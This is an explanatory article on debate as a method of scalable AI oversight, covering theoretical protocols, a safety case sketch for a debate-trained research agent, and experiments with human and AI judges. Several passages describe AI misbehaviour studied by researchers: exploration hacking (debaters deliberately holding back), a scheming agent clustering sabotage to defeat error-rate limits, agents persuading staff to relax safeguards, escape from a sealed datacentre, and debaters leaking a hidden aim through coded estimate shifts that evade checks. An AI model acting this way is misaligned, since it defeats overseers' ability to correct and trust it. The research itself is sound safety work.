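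The protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement accurately on any question and that people's mistakes are random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions. In their design, the debate continues after training, without human judges, and users trust Alice's answer as long as Bob does not object. A developer would then pay to generate and check a full argument for every answer.

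### Making the liar find the mistake

Complete arguments can be very long. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare the requirement to asking a programmer to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Their own protocol examines only part of the argument:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
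2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. Alice breaks that subclaim down further, and the process repeats until a person can judge what remains.

Alice earns more the further Bob's probabilities are from the truth, but only if she correctly says whether they are too high or too low. In the example with 1,000 subclaims, Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she will almost certainly choose a true subclaim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. She therefore earns almost nothing, and Bob never has to find the flaw.

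But a dishonest Bob could say the same thing about 1,000 true subclaims. The protocol cannot distinguish these cases and rejects both. An honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. When all 1,000 subclaims have to be true, ρ is 1,000, so a 0.1 per cent doubt about each can add up to certainty that the conclusion is false.

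Arguments from many separate pieces of evidence can be far more stable. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion depends on what the majority found. At least 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A doubt of 0.1 per cent about each study then creates a doubt of at most 0.4 per cent about the conclusion.

Bob can defeat a false answer whether or not the argument for it is stable, but a true answer can win only if its argument is stable. The protocol therefore deals with obfuscation by refusing some true answers instead of accepting false ones. Such a system would be less capable than one that answers everything, but its answers could still be useful to someone who had no other way to check them. How much it would have to refuse depends on the subject. A single bug can ruin a program, so an argument that every line of code is correct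 is fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice could instead supply enough tests to make a convincing case, even if Bob doubts each one individually.

Their theorem limits how much more computing Bob needs than Alice, but the limit includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 64 with two subclaims and about a billion with ten. To keep it small, Alice would have to split a large argument into many layers with few subclaims at each step, but the reward guaranteed to an honest Alice shrinks with each layer if ρ is greater than 1. With ρ equal to 4 and five layers below the original claim, the guarantee is 1/4,096, while the reward from the final round alone can be as high as 1. Training would have to pick up this small advantage among much larger variations in reward. These figures come from worst-case proofs, and real debaters may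 do much better, but the theorem does not show that honesty would require few resources in practice.

The guarantee also assumes that Alice commits to a strategy before Bob chooses his (a Stackelberg equilibrium). For any strategy she picks, some Bob within the resource limits can stop her from gaining on average by giving false answers, but which Bob can do this depends on her strategy. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects the definition.

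The developer could notice some failures. If Alice can't find stable arguments with parts she can answer, her average reward against a well-trained Bob falls below a known level.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) obtains a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob works out how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in them, using a measure from complexity theory that is equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how the conclusion would change if subclaims were wrong. The debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

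With the drug studies, Bob would pick at random from the 200 that Alice says are favourable. If the majority does not support the drug, at least 50 of the 200 must be wrong, and he has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those. If Alice instead relied on 50 favourable studies out of 99, a single mistake could overturn her conclusion, and Bob could object that the argument was too fragile.

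Every false claim rests on at least one false subclaim, and Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one at each level. Over d levels, he catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, this is 1 in 1,024. To be 95 per cent sure of catching a lie at that rate, the developer would need to run the debate about 3,070 times, with one human judgement per run. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything at the bottom instead would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

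Honesty is a dominant strategy in this game, the best choice whatever the other debater does. An honest Alice with a sufficiently robust argument always wins, and Bob's method works against any Alice. This guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate allows mistakes on some questions as long as the average is good. Li and colleagues say that dominant strategies are much easier to train for than Stackelberg equilibria. The incentive to be honest could still be weak in a single run, since in the example above a liar might win 1,023 times out of 1,024.

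Bob only has to understand the argument's structure well enough to choose where to look. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, so he could be much less capable than Alice. When an argument is robust enough, this makes it easier for an overseer to keep up with the system it oversees, which was Christiano's main concern.

The protocol does not help with the argument that has 1,000 essential subclaims. If the limit on ρ is lower than 1,000, Alice loses even if all of them are true. If the developer raises the limit to 1,000, Bob again catches a lie once in 1,000 tries. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for one judgement at a time. For these 1,000 subclaims, being right at least 95 per cent of the time takes at least 900 judgements, including any that Bob predicts for himself. The protocol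 is "instance-optimal" because this kind of limit applies to each particular argument, not just the hardest ones.

A real debater may know from experience where mistakes are likely, and Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. They regard the restriction to robust arguments as natural, since people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgements all being right. Barnes and Christiano had considered much the same restriction and concluded that it would exclude many important decisions. Which view is right depends on the questions people want answered, and the mathematics doesn't settle it.

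### How much the judge has to read

Theory is most encouraging about how much human time debate needs. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict. They represent a computation as a circuit of simple logic gates, each combining two bits into one. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate, and the other, Bob, names one that is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, its output and its two inputs.

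If the circuit has s gates, naming one takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. That limit is 23 bits for a circuit of 1,048,576 gates and 33 bits for one about 1,000 times as large.

If a question is a million bits long and its answer depends on every bit, the judge must read at least about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000). The paper concludes that around 20 queries are enough, however complex the computation, but this figure is better understood as a minimum. The maximum depends on how much work it takes to check the debate. If the checking circuit has as many gates as the square of the question's length, the limit is about 43 bits. This is still very few, and the number would grow slowly as questions became longer.

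This measure leaves out the work of the debaters, who again have unlimited computing in the proofs. Alice still has to write down a million outputs, and Bob has to find the wrong one. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, since checking a logic gate is much easier than deciding whether a medical study is flawed. The result suggests that a developer could keep human judging to a small amount, but this would not reduce the computing needed.

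### When the AI's advantage is what it has learned

All of these results assume that the AI's advantage over the judge is in computing. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) suggests that its real advantage is more likely to be knowledge of facts about the world that people haven't learned. One example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Problems of this kind may be intractable in the worst case, but AlphaFold probably succeeds because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature.

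They also point out that earlier work mostly studies debaters who already know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters must learn this from experience. They receive a series of questions, propose an answer to each, exchange arguments and see the judge's verdict. They never see the true answers, and the measure of success is how many of their proposed answers are wrong.

In this setting, two debaters who each try to limit their own worst possible losses may learn nothing. Lechner and colleagues construct an example in which the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round. A critic who never objects is doing as well as it can in the worst case, because its opponent might always have an irrefutable argument. There is a one in four chance that the proposer starts with the wrong answer and an argument that the critic could have refuted. In that case, the critic lets it pass, the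 judge accepts it, and the proposer repeats the mistake forever. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected number of wrong answers is at least 250. Penalising the critic only for losing rounds that it could have won gives it a reason to object, and the expected number falls to at most 1.5.

A critic trained on its average results would also have a reason to object, so this example is less worrying for real training than its numbers imply. In another example, which does not depend on a passive critic, competing debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, even with the improved objective, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. The possible judges disagree about the right answer to only one question, so cooperating debaters have very little to learn. Competing debaters try to win, and the winning argument depends on a detail of the judge that changes unpredictably from question to question.

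Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating debaters. But their debaters share the goal of giving true answers, and debate is meant for situations in which nobody can assume debaters have that goal. A developer could not reward this goal directly either, because the true answers are never available.

The judge's mistakes may be a more serious problem. Suppose the best possible debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues show that for some problems, k wrong verdicts force even cooperating debaters to make a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. If d is 10 and the judge is wrong 100 times, they would make on the order of 1,000 mistakes, although the exact number depends on a constant that the theorem does not give. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the correct answers with some errors, its error rate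 eventually falls to about the error rate of that feedback. With debate it may stay several times higher, so money could be better spent on a more accurate judge than on stronger debaters.

### What the theorems leave out

Training may not find honest strategies even if theory shows that they can win. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. This should be less likely if honesty is a dominant strategy, because it then remains the best choice throughout, but a model learns from a limited number of noisy results and may never discover its best choice. Any safety case for a system trained by debate therefore needs evidence about the training itself.

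The theorems also compare honest debaters with dishonest ones, but a developer choosing a method has to compare honest debaters with AI that never debates. Suppose an ordinary model answers a question using 1 unit of computing, while in a debate about the same question a liar uses 1,000 units and an honest debater uses 1,100. The honest debater would use only 10 per cent more computing than the liar, but 1,100 times as much as the ordinary model. None of these theorems shows whether Irving and colleagues were right to hope that debaters would match AI trained without safety measures.

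## What must hold before honest answers make a system safe

Even if training produced debaters that almost always told the truth, a developer would still have to show that nothing terrible could happen when they didn't. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketch one for a system trained by debate. They don't think anyone could make the case convincingly with current techniques, but they list the conditions it would have to meet, which don't include keeping up with other AI projects.

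### A researcher in a sealed datacentre

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company using a slightly superhuman model for its own AI research. One copy, the oracle, discusses research plans with staff and can't run code. Another copy is an agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send the agent a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. It then sends back something like a research paper, and staff reset the datacentre. The company avoids questions that depend on value judgements.

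The main danger they consider is sabotage. The agent might fake data or hide a bug in its code so that the company trusts a false result. They also list malicious code in the agent's output and escape from the datacentre, but work through only the case of sabotage. To rule it out, the company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
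2. Near that equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. While the agent is in use, its error rate stays below a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The oracle needs a similar argument of its own, because it could do harm by persuading or misleading the staff.

### What evidence the claims need

To show that training has reached an equilibrium, the company would need a proof that models of realistic size can reach one, and evidence from training records that further training brings little improvement. But the debaters might have stopped improving on purpose. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn more reward, to keep training from reinforcing it. For example, both debaters might avoid pointing out a type of flaw that they don't want people to learn to spot.

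Buhl and colleagues therefore want evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. One proposed test keeps Alice fixed and trains Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back, although Bob could be holding back during the test too. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to get a robust guarantee that neither debater is holding back.

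When the UK's AI Security Institute posted a version of the safety case on a forum, one commenter argued that this requirement contains most of the alignment problem. In its strongest form, the requirement is that the AI reveal anything it knows that people could check, even a password it would never find by trial and error. The same commenter thought some cases of exploration hacking looked very manageable at particular levels of capability. If so, a company could defend this claim more easily for a modest system than for the strongest one it could build.

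The claim that mistakes are rare depends on comparing debate with an imaginary process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each line of debate. This process is too large to run in practice, so the company would need a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers, and reasons to think the process usually finds the truth. Obfuscated arguments could undermine the proof, so Buhl and colleagues build their case around prover-estimator debate, which gives no answer when an argument is too fragile.

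The imaginary process could also be wrong. Good research often depends on taste that nobody can defend step by step. A false conclusion might survive because a word changes meaning between subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim would miss the change. People also make systematic mistakes. The company could hold trial debates in mathematics and compare the verdicts with known answers, but success there might not carry over to other subjects. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by judges to cancel out during training. But in a result from Lechner and colleagues, a few wrong verdicts cause many more wrong answers, which is a reason to worry about mistakes that happen where they do the most harm.

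The company keeps training the agent while using it, to stop the error rate from drifting. Debaters argue over every answer and action, for example about whether an action is the right next step. Developers update the model at regular intervals. The evidence would be records showing that the updates come often enough and reach every copy.

The finished paper gets a stricter check, in which another copy of the model, trained as a checker, debates it several times. Staff use the paper only if it passes every debate. If a false paper has a 20 per cent chance of passing one debate, and the results are independent, it has about a 0.03 per cent chance of passing five. But if all five debates miss the same errors, that chance could still be 20 per cent.

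*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for justifying systems after they have been developed. Safety-critical industries instead use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. If the company works on its argument before training begins, this criticism applies less to the debate safety case than to most, because much of that case concerns training.

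### How many mistakes a deployment can tolerate

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and makes mistakes in 0.1 per cent of them, or ten a day on average. The company can tolerate this if the worst mistake wastes an afternoon's computing. But if any one mistake is enough to cause a disaster, and mistakes are independent, the chance of a disaster on the first day is more than 99.99 per cent. Even with an error rate of one in a million, the chance of a disaster within a year would be 97 per cent.

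The case therefore works only where the stakes are low. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the average over a long period matters. Buhl and colleagues multiply the most damage one decision can do by the number of decisions before the next update. This total must be small compared with everything at stake. If a bad decision costs at most £1,000 and the company updates the model every 500 decisions, the agent can do at most £500,000 of damage before training starts to correct it.

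Buhl and colleagues also ask how many bad actions the agent would need in a single run to sabotage research. Suppose it needs 30 and does one run a day. If mistakes are independent and average ten a day, the chance of 30 or more in one day is about one in four million. But they assume that the agent may be scheming, and a schemer would not spread its mistakes evenly. It could make 30 mistakes every third day and none on the others, and still average ten a day. The company therefore needs a limit on the mistakes in each run, which an average error rate does not provide. Frequent retraining helps only with mistakes that the debates catch.

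None of these calculations involves rivals. The company has to know how often its agent is wrong, how much damage its mistakes can do, and whether the remaining answers are useful to its researchers. Suppose the agent declines 60 of every 100 questions and takes twice as long as a rival's agent to write papers on the other 40. It could still be useful enough if those papers are reliable and better than the staff could have written. Buhl and colleagues suggest that early systems with roughly human-level general ability, used under careful conditions, could do essential alignment research in a low-stakes setting. This supports Cohen's view that a project can benefit from debate without matching anyone else's AI.

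### Where rivals come back in

Christiano's definition of low stakes requires that no AI system anywhere in the world be able to corrupt the training process quickly or seize control of resources. A rival's system could break this condition even if the company's own agent stayed honest. Buhl and colleagues apply the idea to a single datacentre, so their argument could show that the company's agent will not cause a catastrophe, but not that the company is safe from agents built by others.

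The company might also have a stronger system, trained without debate. Suppose that system finishes in a day what the debate-trained agent finishes in a week. The safety case for the slower agent is as good as before, but it protects nobody if the staff switch to the faster one. Competitive pressure could also lead the company to allow longer runs, skip resets or connect the agent to the internet, and each change would make a mistake more harmful. Replying to a comment, a co-author of the safety case calls the low-stakes claim its weakest part and adds that the sketch does not cover enough of the danger that the set-up won't be maintained, for example because the agent persuades people to relax it or interferes with its own training.

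Another commenter points out that a system able to do alignment research could also do research that makes AI more powerful. The company might have little time before somebody used such a system to speed up AI development, so it should decide in advance what to ask.

Wei Dai asked whether the institute would write a "competitiveness case" to go with the safety case. Geoffrey Irving answered with an analogy from physics. Suppose AI systems have discovered a better theory than Newton's, but people can only check answers that use Newton's. Debate might still establish that a question falls outside the range where Newton's theory has been tested, so that the system declines to answer it. People could then safely use the older theory within that range, though this would limit what they can get from the AI. Irving thinks this limit is acceptable unless success requires the better theory, for instance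 because it gives a necessary edge in a contest between AI systems. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that success does not require it.

Wei Dai doubts that the analogy carries over to philosophy. People can see that some philosophical theories give wrong answers to particular questions, but they can't say exactly where those theories are right. This matters for a system meant to decline questions outside its range. The limit could matter much less for more concrete work, such as finding a bug in a planned safeguard.

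Competition would matter most if it pushed the company into deploying a highly superhuman system. Buhl and colleagues expect the low-stakes assumption to fail for the most dangerous of these systems. The company could then no longer rely on retraining to correct the agent in time, so the claim about drift would also fail.

### Debaters who ignore the question

Joe Collman argues in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* that debaters could leave the question unanswered even if they persuade the judge only of true things. Suppose the question is what 2 + 2 equals. Alice says 4. Bob describes something people could do immediately to make advanced AI less dangerous, and argues that he should win. The judge has been told to choose the better answer. But a judge who cares about consequences has a reason to choose Bob, because his win will train the debaters to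 volunteer such information in future.

Extremely capable debaters would nearly always know something more valuable than the answer, which would rarely have much to do with the question. If answers have a maximum length, any arithmetic Bob includes leaves him less room for something the judge values more. Collman is over 99 per cent confident that this is a problem for optimal debaters before such a judge. He is about 70 per cent sure that there is no trivial fix he has missed and that developers can't safely ignore the problem. He suspects that it would appear fairly soon after a system became better than its users at choosing which question to ask.

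One commenter objected that the judge has already read both answers, so the judge can use Bob's information and still declare Alice the winner. Collman replied that the judge would choose Bob for the sake of future debates. He gave the example of someone in a burning building who asks what time to have lunch. If one debater suggests one o'clock and the other warns of the fire, few people would reward the first.

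The commenter also argues that if ignoring questions is harmful, a sensible judge would refuse to reward it. Collman answers that a judge might accept this as a general rule and still make an exception, sometimes rightly. This troubles him because an ignored question would no longer be a strong sign that something had gone wrong. The developer could also no longer guide training by choosing the questions, or limit debates to subjects on which it trusts the judge.

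The incentive depends on the verdict affecting later debates. Collman expects that if the training signal had been the debaters' only good argument for ignoring the question, they would go back to answering it once they knew training had ended. In the safety case, however, the company protects against drift by training the agent for as long as it is in use, which would also preserve the incentive.

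Collman considers several remedies:

- **Hide the answers that people judge.** The developer shows users an answer only when an AI has predicted the human verdict. The human judge then has no reason to pick an answer for its immediate effects, but can still want to send a training signal.
- **Choose a judge who always follows rules.** A skilled debater might talk the judge out of it, and people might not want a system built on such inflexible values.
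- **Add an advocate for the rules.** If a persuasive case for following the rules existed, a strong debater would already be relying on it. The advocate could help only occasionally.
- **Use a judge that is not human.** Collman thinks this may be necessary, but does not know how to build a suitable one.
- **Restrict the answers.** Yes-or-no questions and multiple choice leave no room for Bob's plan, and Collman thinks they remove the problem in practice.

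Restricting the answers reduces competitiveness the most. Twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one of about a million possible answers, so the developer might have to run 20 debates to learn what it could have learned from one unrestricted answer. The developer also has to know the possible answers beforehand. Collman warns that people may not use such a system, in which case its safety would achieve little. A company with one important question to settle might still find 20 debates worthwhile.

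The debates in the safety case already have much of this form. The debaters argue about whether an answer is true or an action is right, and the judge settles only a small part of the dispute. Collman expects debates judged in small pieces to suffer less, because the judge sees little of the argument for breaking the rules. But he thinks the temptation returns at every step, since debaters can put valuable information into their arguments as well as their answers. His objection is strongest when the debaters are very capable and can say anything they like. A developer using a weaker system for narrow questions might finish its work before the problem appeared.

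### Correct answers chosen for another purpose

A debater could also answer every question correctly and still do harm through its choice among correct answers. *Unexploitable search*, a follow-up by the same institute, gives the example of an AI that advises researchers on which experiments to run first. Each piece of advice is sound, but the AI never mentions what the researchers have overlooked. A limit on errors would not stop this, because the AI could give such advice 10,000 times without making a false statement.

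A commenter replied that debate could catch this particular AI, since advice that mentioned the oversight would beat advice that omitted it. The harder case is sabotage so subtle that people could not recognise it even after the best possible explanation.

The follow-up proposes another game to make such choices less predictable. Bob secretly picks a test for suspicious answers, then Alice answers. She wins if her answer passes. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can produce a similarly good answer that passes. Alice does best by varying her answers so that no single test catches many of them. Assuming for simplicity that every bad answer has a good one of similar quality close by, the ideal version guarantees only that at least half of her answers are good. One commenter feared that the game would push a harmless Alice to give bad answers half the time. One of the proposal's authors replied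 that if bad answers are rare among the good-scoring ones, an Alice who always behaves well is already close to the equilibrium.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) proves that a debater can pursue a hidden aim while the judge still reaches the right verdict. In the paper's model, the debater wants to win but also pursues another objective as far as it can without letting its chance of winning fall below a set level. For example, a debater that has to show a bridge is unsafe might also want to suggest that the owners neglected its maintenance. Several sets of accurate evidence would win the debate, so it chooses the one that suggests neglect.

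The proof uses the doubly efficient protocol, in which Alice estimates a probability for each step and Bob can dispute an estimate. Alice raises all her estimates slightly if the hidden fact is true and lowers them slightly if it is false. No single shift is large enough for Bob to win a dispute, so the outcome of the debate hardly changes. But the transcript reveals information about the hidden fact, and the amount grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the shift, until it levels off.

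When the final answer is not very sensitive to individual judgements (K equal to 1), the guarantee covers only shifts below about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, the information would take about six million steps to level off, although slightly larger shifts might also get past Bob and work faster. Holland and colleagues measure what the transcript reveals, not whether anyone would believe it or come to harm.

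As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a whole series of estimates for leaning in one direction. Checking 256 steps together can expose a consistent shift 16 times smaller than checking one step can. If the shift is large enough for the new check to detect, Alice wins less than 1 per cent of the time, while an honest Alice defending a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time. But the judge has more to check, which uses up some of the time the protocol was meant to save. Alice could also pass the check by raising some estimates and lowering others according to a code, keeping the average shift near zero. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied. They also suggest shorter debates and tighter control over who reads the transcripts, but say that each would need its own analysis of how it affects the accuracy of the verdicts.

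## Experiments that test whether debate helps a judge

The safety case assumes that a judge who hears both sides reaches better verdicts. Researchers can test this without training any debaters. They take questions with known answers, have AI models or people argue for different answers, and count how often a judge picks the right one. Because the debaters haven't learned from any verdicts, the results apply mainly to debate used at deployment rather than in training.

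### Early results

Irving and colleagues first tested whether debate helps a judge in their 2018 paper. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard dataset of such images. Two debaters saw the whole image, claimed that it showed different digits, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when the debaters chose them. With four pixels, its accuracy was 48.2 per cent with random pixels and 85.2 per cent with debate.

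Debate helped people less with reading comprehension. In *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed readers arguments for a right answer and a wrong one, followed by counter-arguments. The readers answered about as accurately without any arguments.

Results improved when researchers hid the text from the judge. In a study by Michael and colleagues (2023), people who had read a story argued about it to judges who had not. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the mistakes in consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters that picked their most persuasive drafts, a much milder form of optimisation than training.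 Debate raised the accuracy of weaker AI judges from 48 to 76 per cent and that of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy, but whether it beat letting the judge answer alone depended on the task. They warned that consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

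A debater who can see a text hidden from the judge can quote the sentence that settles the question. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore suspect that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge check an argument. Someone supervising a more capable AI may have all the evidence and still not understand it.

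### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues hid no information from the judge. A proposer solved a problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and each then made two speeches. The judge, a weaker model, saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy comparison, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. No model had to defend an answer it disagreed with, so this consultancy was harder for debate to beat than the earlier ones.

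The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The main measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying incorrect ones. If a proposer is right 60.8 per cent of the time, a judge who endorses every solution scores 60.8 per cent on accuracy but only 38 out of 100 on macro-F1. The table also includes changes in accuracy, which the team published later in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

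| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems solved alone, debater / judge | Change in macro-F1 | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | +7.6 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | +10.8 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | +10.9 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | +1.3 |
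| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | +0.6 |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings. The changes in the other two were too small to distinguish from zero, though the experiment could have missed gains of up to about three to five points. Where debate helped, the judge endorsed fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at recognising correct solutions than the judge is when the judge sees only the solution. The judge must also check what the critic says instead of summarising it. Both conditions held in the three pairings that improved, and neither held in the other two. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution for itself in 82 per cent of consultancies but only 31 per cent of debates. Because the conditions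 always held or failed together, these five pairings can't show whether both are necessary. The pairings also differed in other ways, and Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis.

In one experiment, the larger model that had done the debating replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge. The advantage of debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points, almost entirely because the larger judge did better in consultancies. The smaller judge with a critic scored 83.3, while the larger judge without one scored 80.5. A good critic can therefore make up for a weaker judge, but adds much less when the judge is already strong. Simpler wording in the judge's instructions also reduced the original 14-point advantage to 7.3 points.

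The speeches after the critic's opening statement added nothing measurable. In the pairings that improved, judges reached the same verdict with and without these later speeches in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit from one solution and one critique, instead of six pieces of AI writing. In theory, extra rounds help with long arguments, which these problems may not have needed. The extra speeches might still be useful in training.

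The later post added three pairings on mathematics and reported gains in five of eight pairings overall. One of these gains appears only when debate is compared with consultancy. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 74.6 after debates and 68.2 after consultancies, but 75.0 when it saw only the solution, so debate mainly avoided the harm done by a one-sided defence.

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 could favour debate because it penalises judges who usually agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues replied with the accuracy figures and a measure that gives no credit for random guessing, and the gains remained. The commenter also argued that a critic who can agree with the proposer is just a "scaffolded grader", and that oversight research should test opponents who are trying to win.

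This matters because the judges mostly followed the critic. With the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Harder problems probably explain some of this drop, but the post concludes that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping". Following the critic gives good results when the critic is well informed and sincere, but a critic rewarded for winning might be just as well informed and much less sincere.

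### What happens as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how success depends on the difference in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees. It used Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points below their opponent should win about one game in eleven. Each model had a general rating, based on people's comparisons of chatbot answers, and separate ratings for its play as overseer and as opponent in four games.

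In the debate game, the overseer judged two copies of a model as they argued about 20 questions from each of four collections. In Mafia, five villagers tried to identify a secret enemy among the players. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looked for a hidden fault in a program, and in Wargames it tried to stop a simulated AI from escaping.

Engels and colleagues then estimated the chance of successful oversight when the system's general rating was 400 points above the overseer's. They allowed oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and they used the number of stages that gave the best chance of success. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages that each work 80 per cent of the time give a 64 per cent chance overall.

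| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, but a judge who guesses at random in a two-sided debate is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. The estimated judge is therefore barely better than guessing at this gap, and the table does not show that debate is the best form of oversight. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the models in the debate tests spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377.

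Within that range, more capable models were better judges on most of the question sets, but more capable debaters were not much better at misleading judges. The second result is expected when both debaters are copies of one model. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, attackers gained more from being capable than overseers did.

These results support part of Christiano's claim that an overseer must be competitive with the system it oversees. A weak judge does badly even with debaters' help, and the estimated success rate falls as the gap between overseer and system widens. But the results suggest that the judge's own ability matters more than the debaters' strength. The logic puzzle results also suggest this, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles alone but reached a macro-F1 of 90.6 when judging debates between copies of a model that solved 62.5 per cent. An overseer may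 not need to match a system's ability to find answers if it can recognise good criticism of them.

Christiano also requires that the overseer's help come from something that isn't working against the overseer. None of these experiments tested that. Engels and colleagues told their models to act as adversaries, which is different from training a model that then hides its aims. A wrong verdict on a quiz question also does not show that a judge would miss a plot. Elasky and colleagues recommend comparing the critic with the judge before relying on debate, but a developer can do this only on questions with known answers, and only if the critic performs as well as it can in the test.

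### People and AI models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate could change the minds of judges who started with false beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each defending one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

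The human part of the study involved 507 people, each assigned to one of five conditions. About half the people in each condition began with a false general belief about the topic, for example, that supersonic airliners never existed.

| Condition | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
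| Debate read by members of a human panel | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate read by people on a panel with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Among these conditions, only the gain from ordinary debate was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 had the right answer before the debate and 53 had it afterwards. Because fewer than half were right at the start, their score would have risen even if debate had only made them unsure enough to guess. Their final score is not clearly better than guessing, and the difference from consultancy could also be due to chance in groups of this size. The study is good evidence that debate made judges doubt false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it helped them find the right answer.

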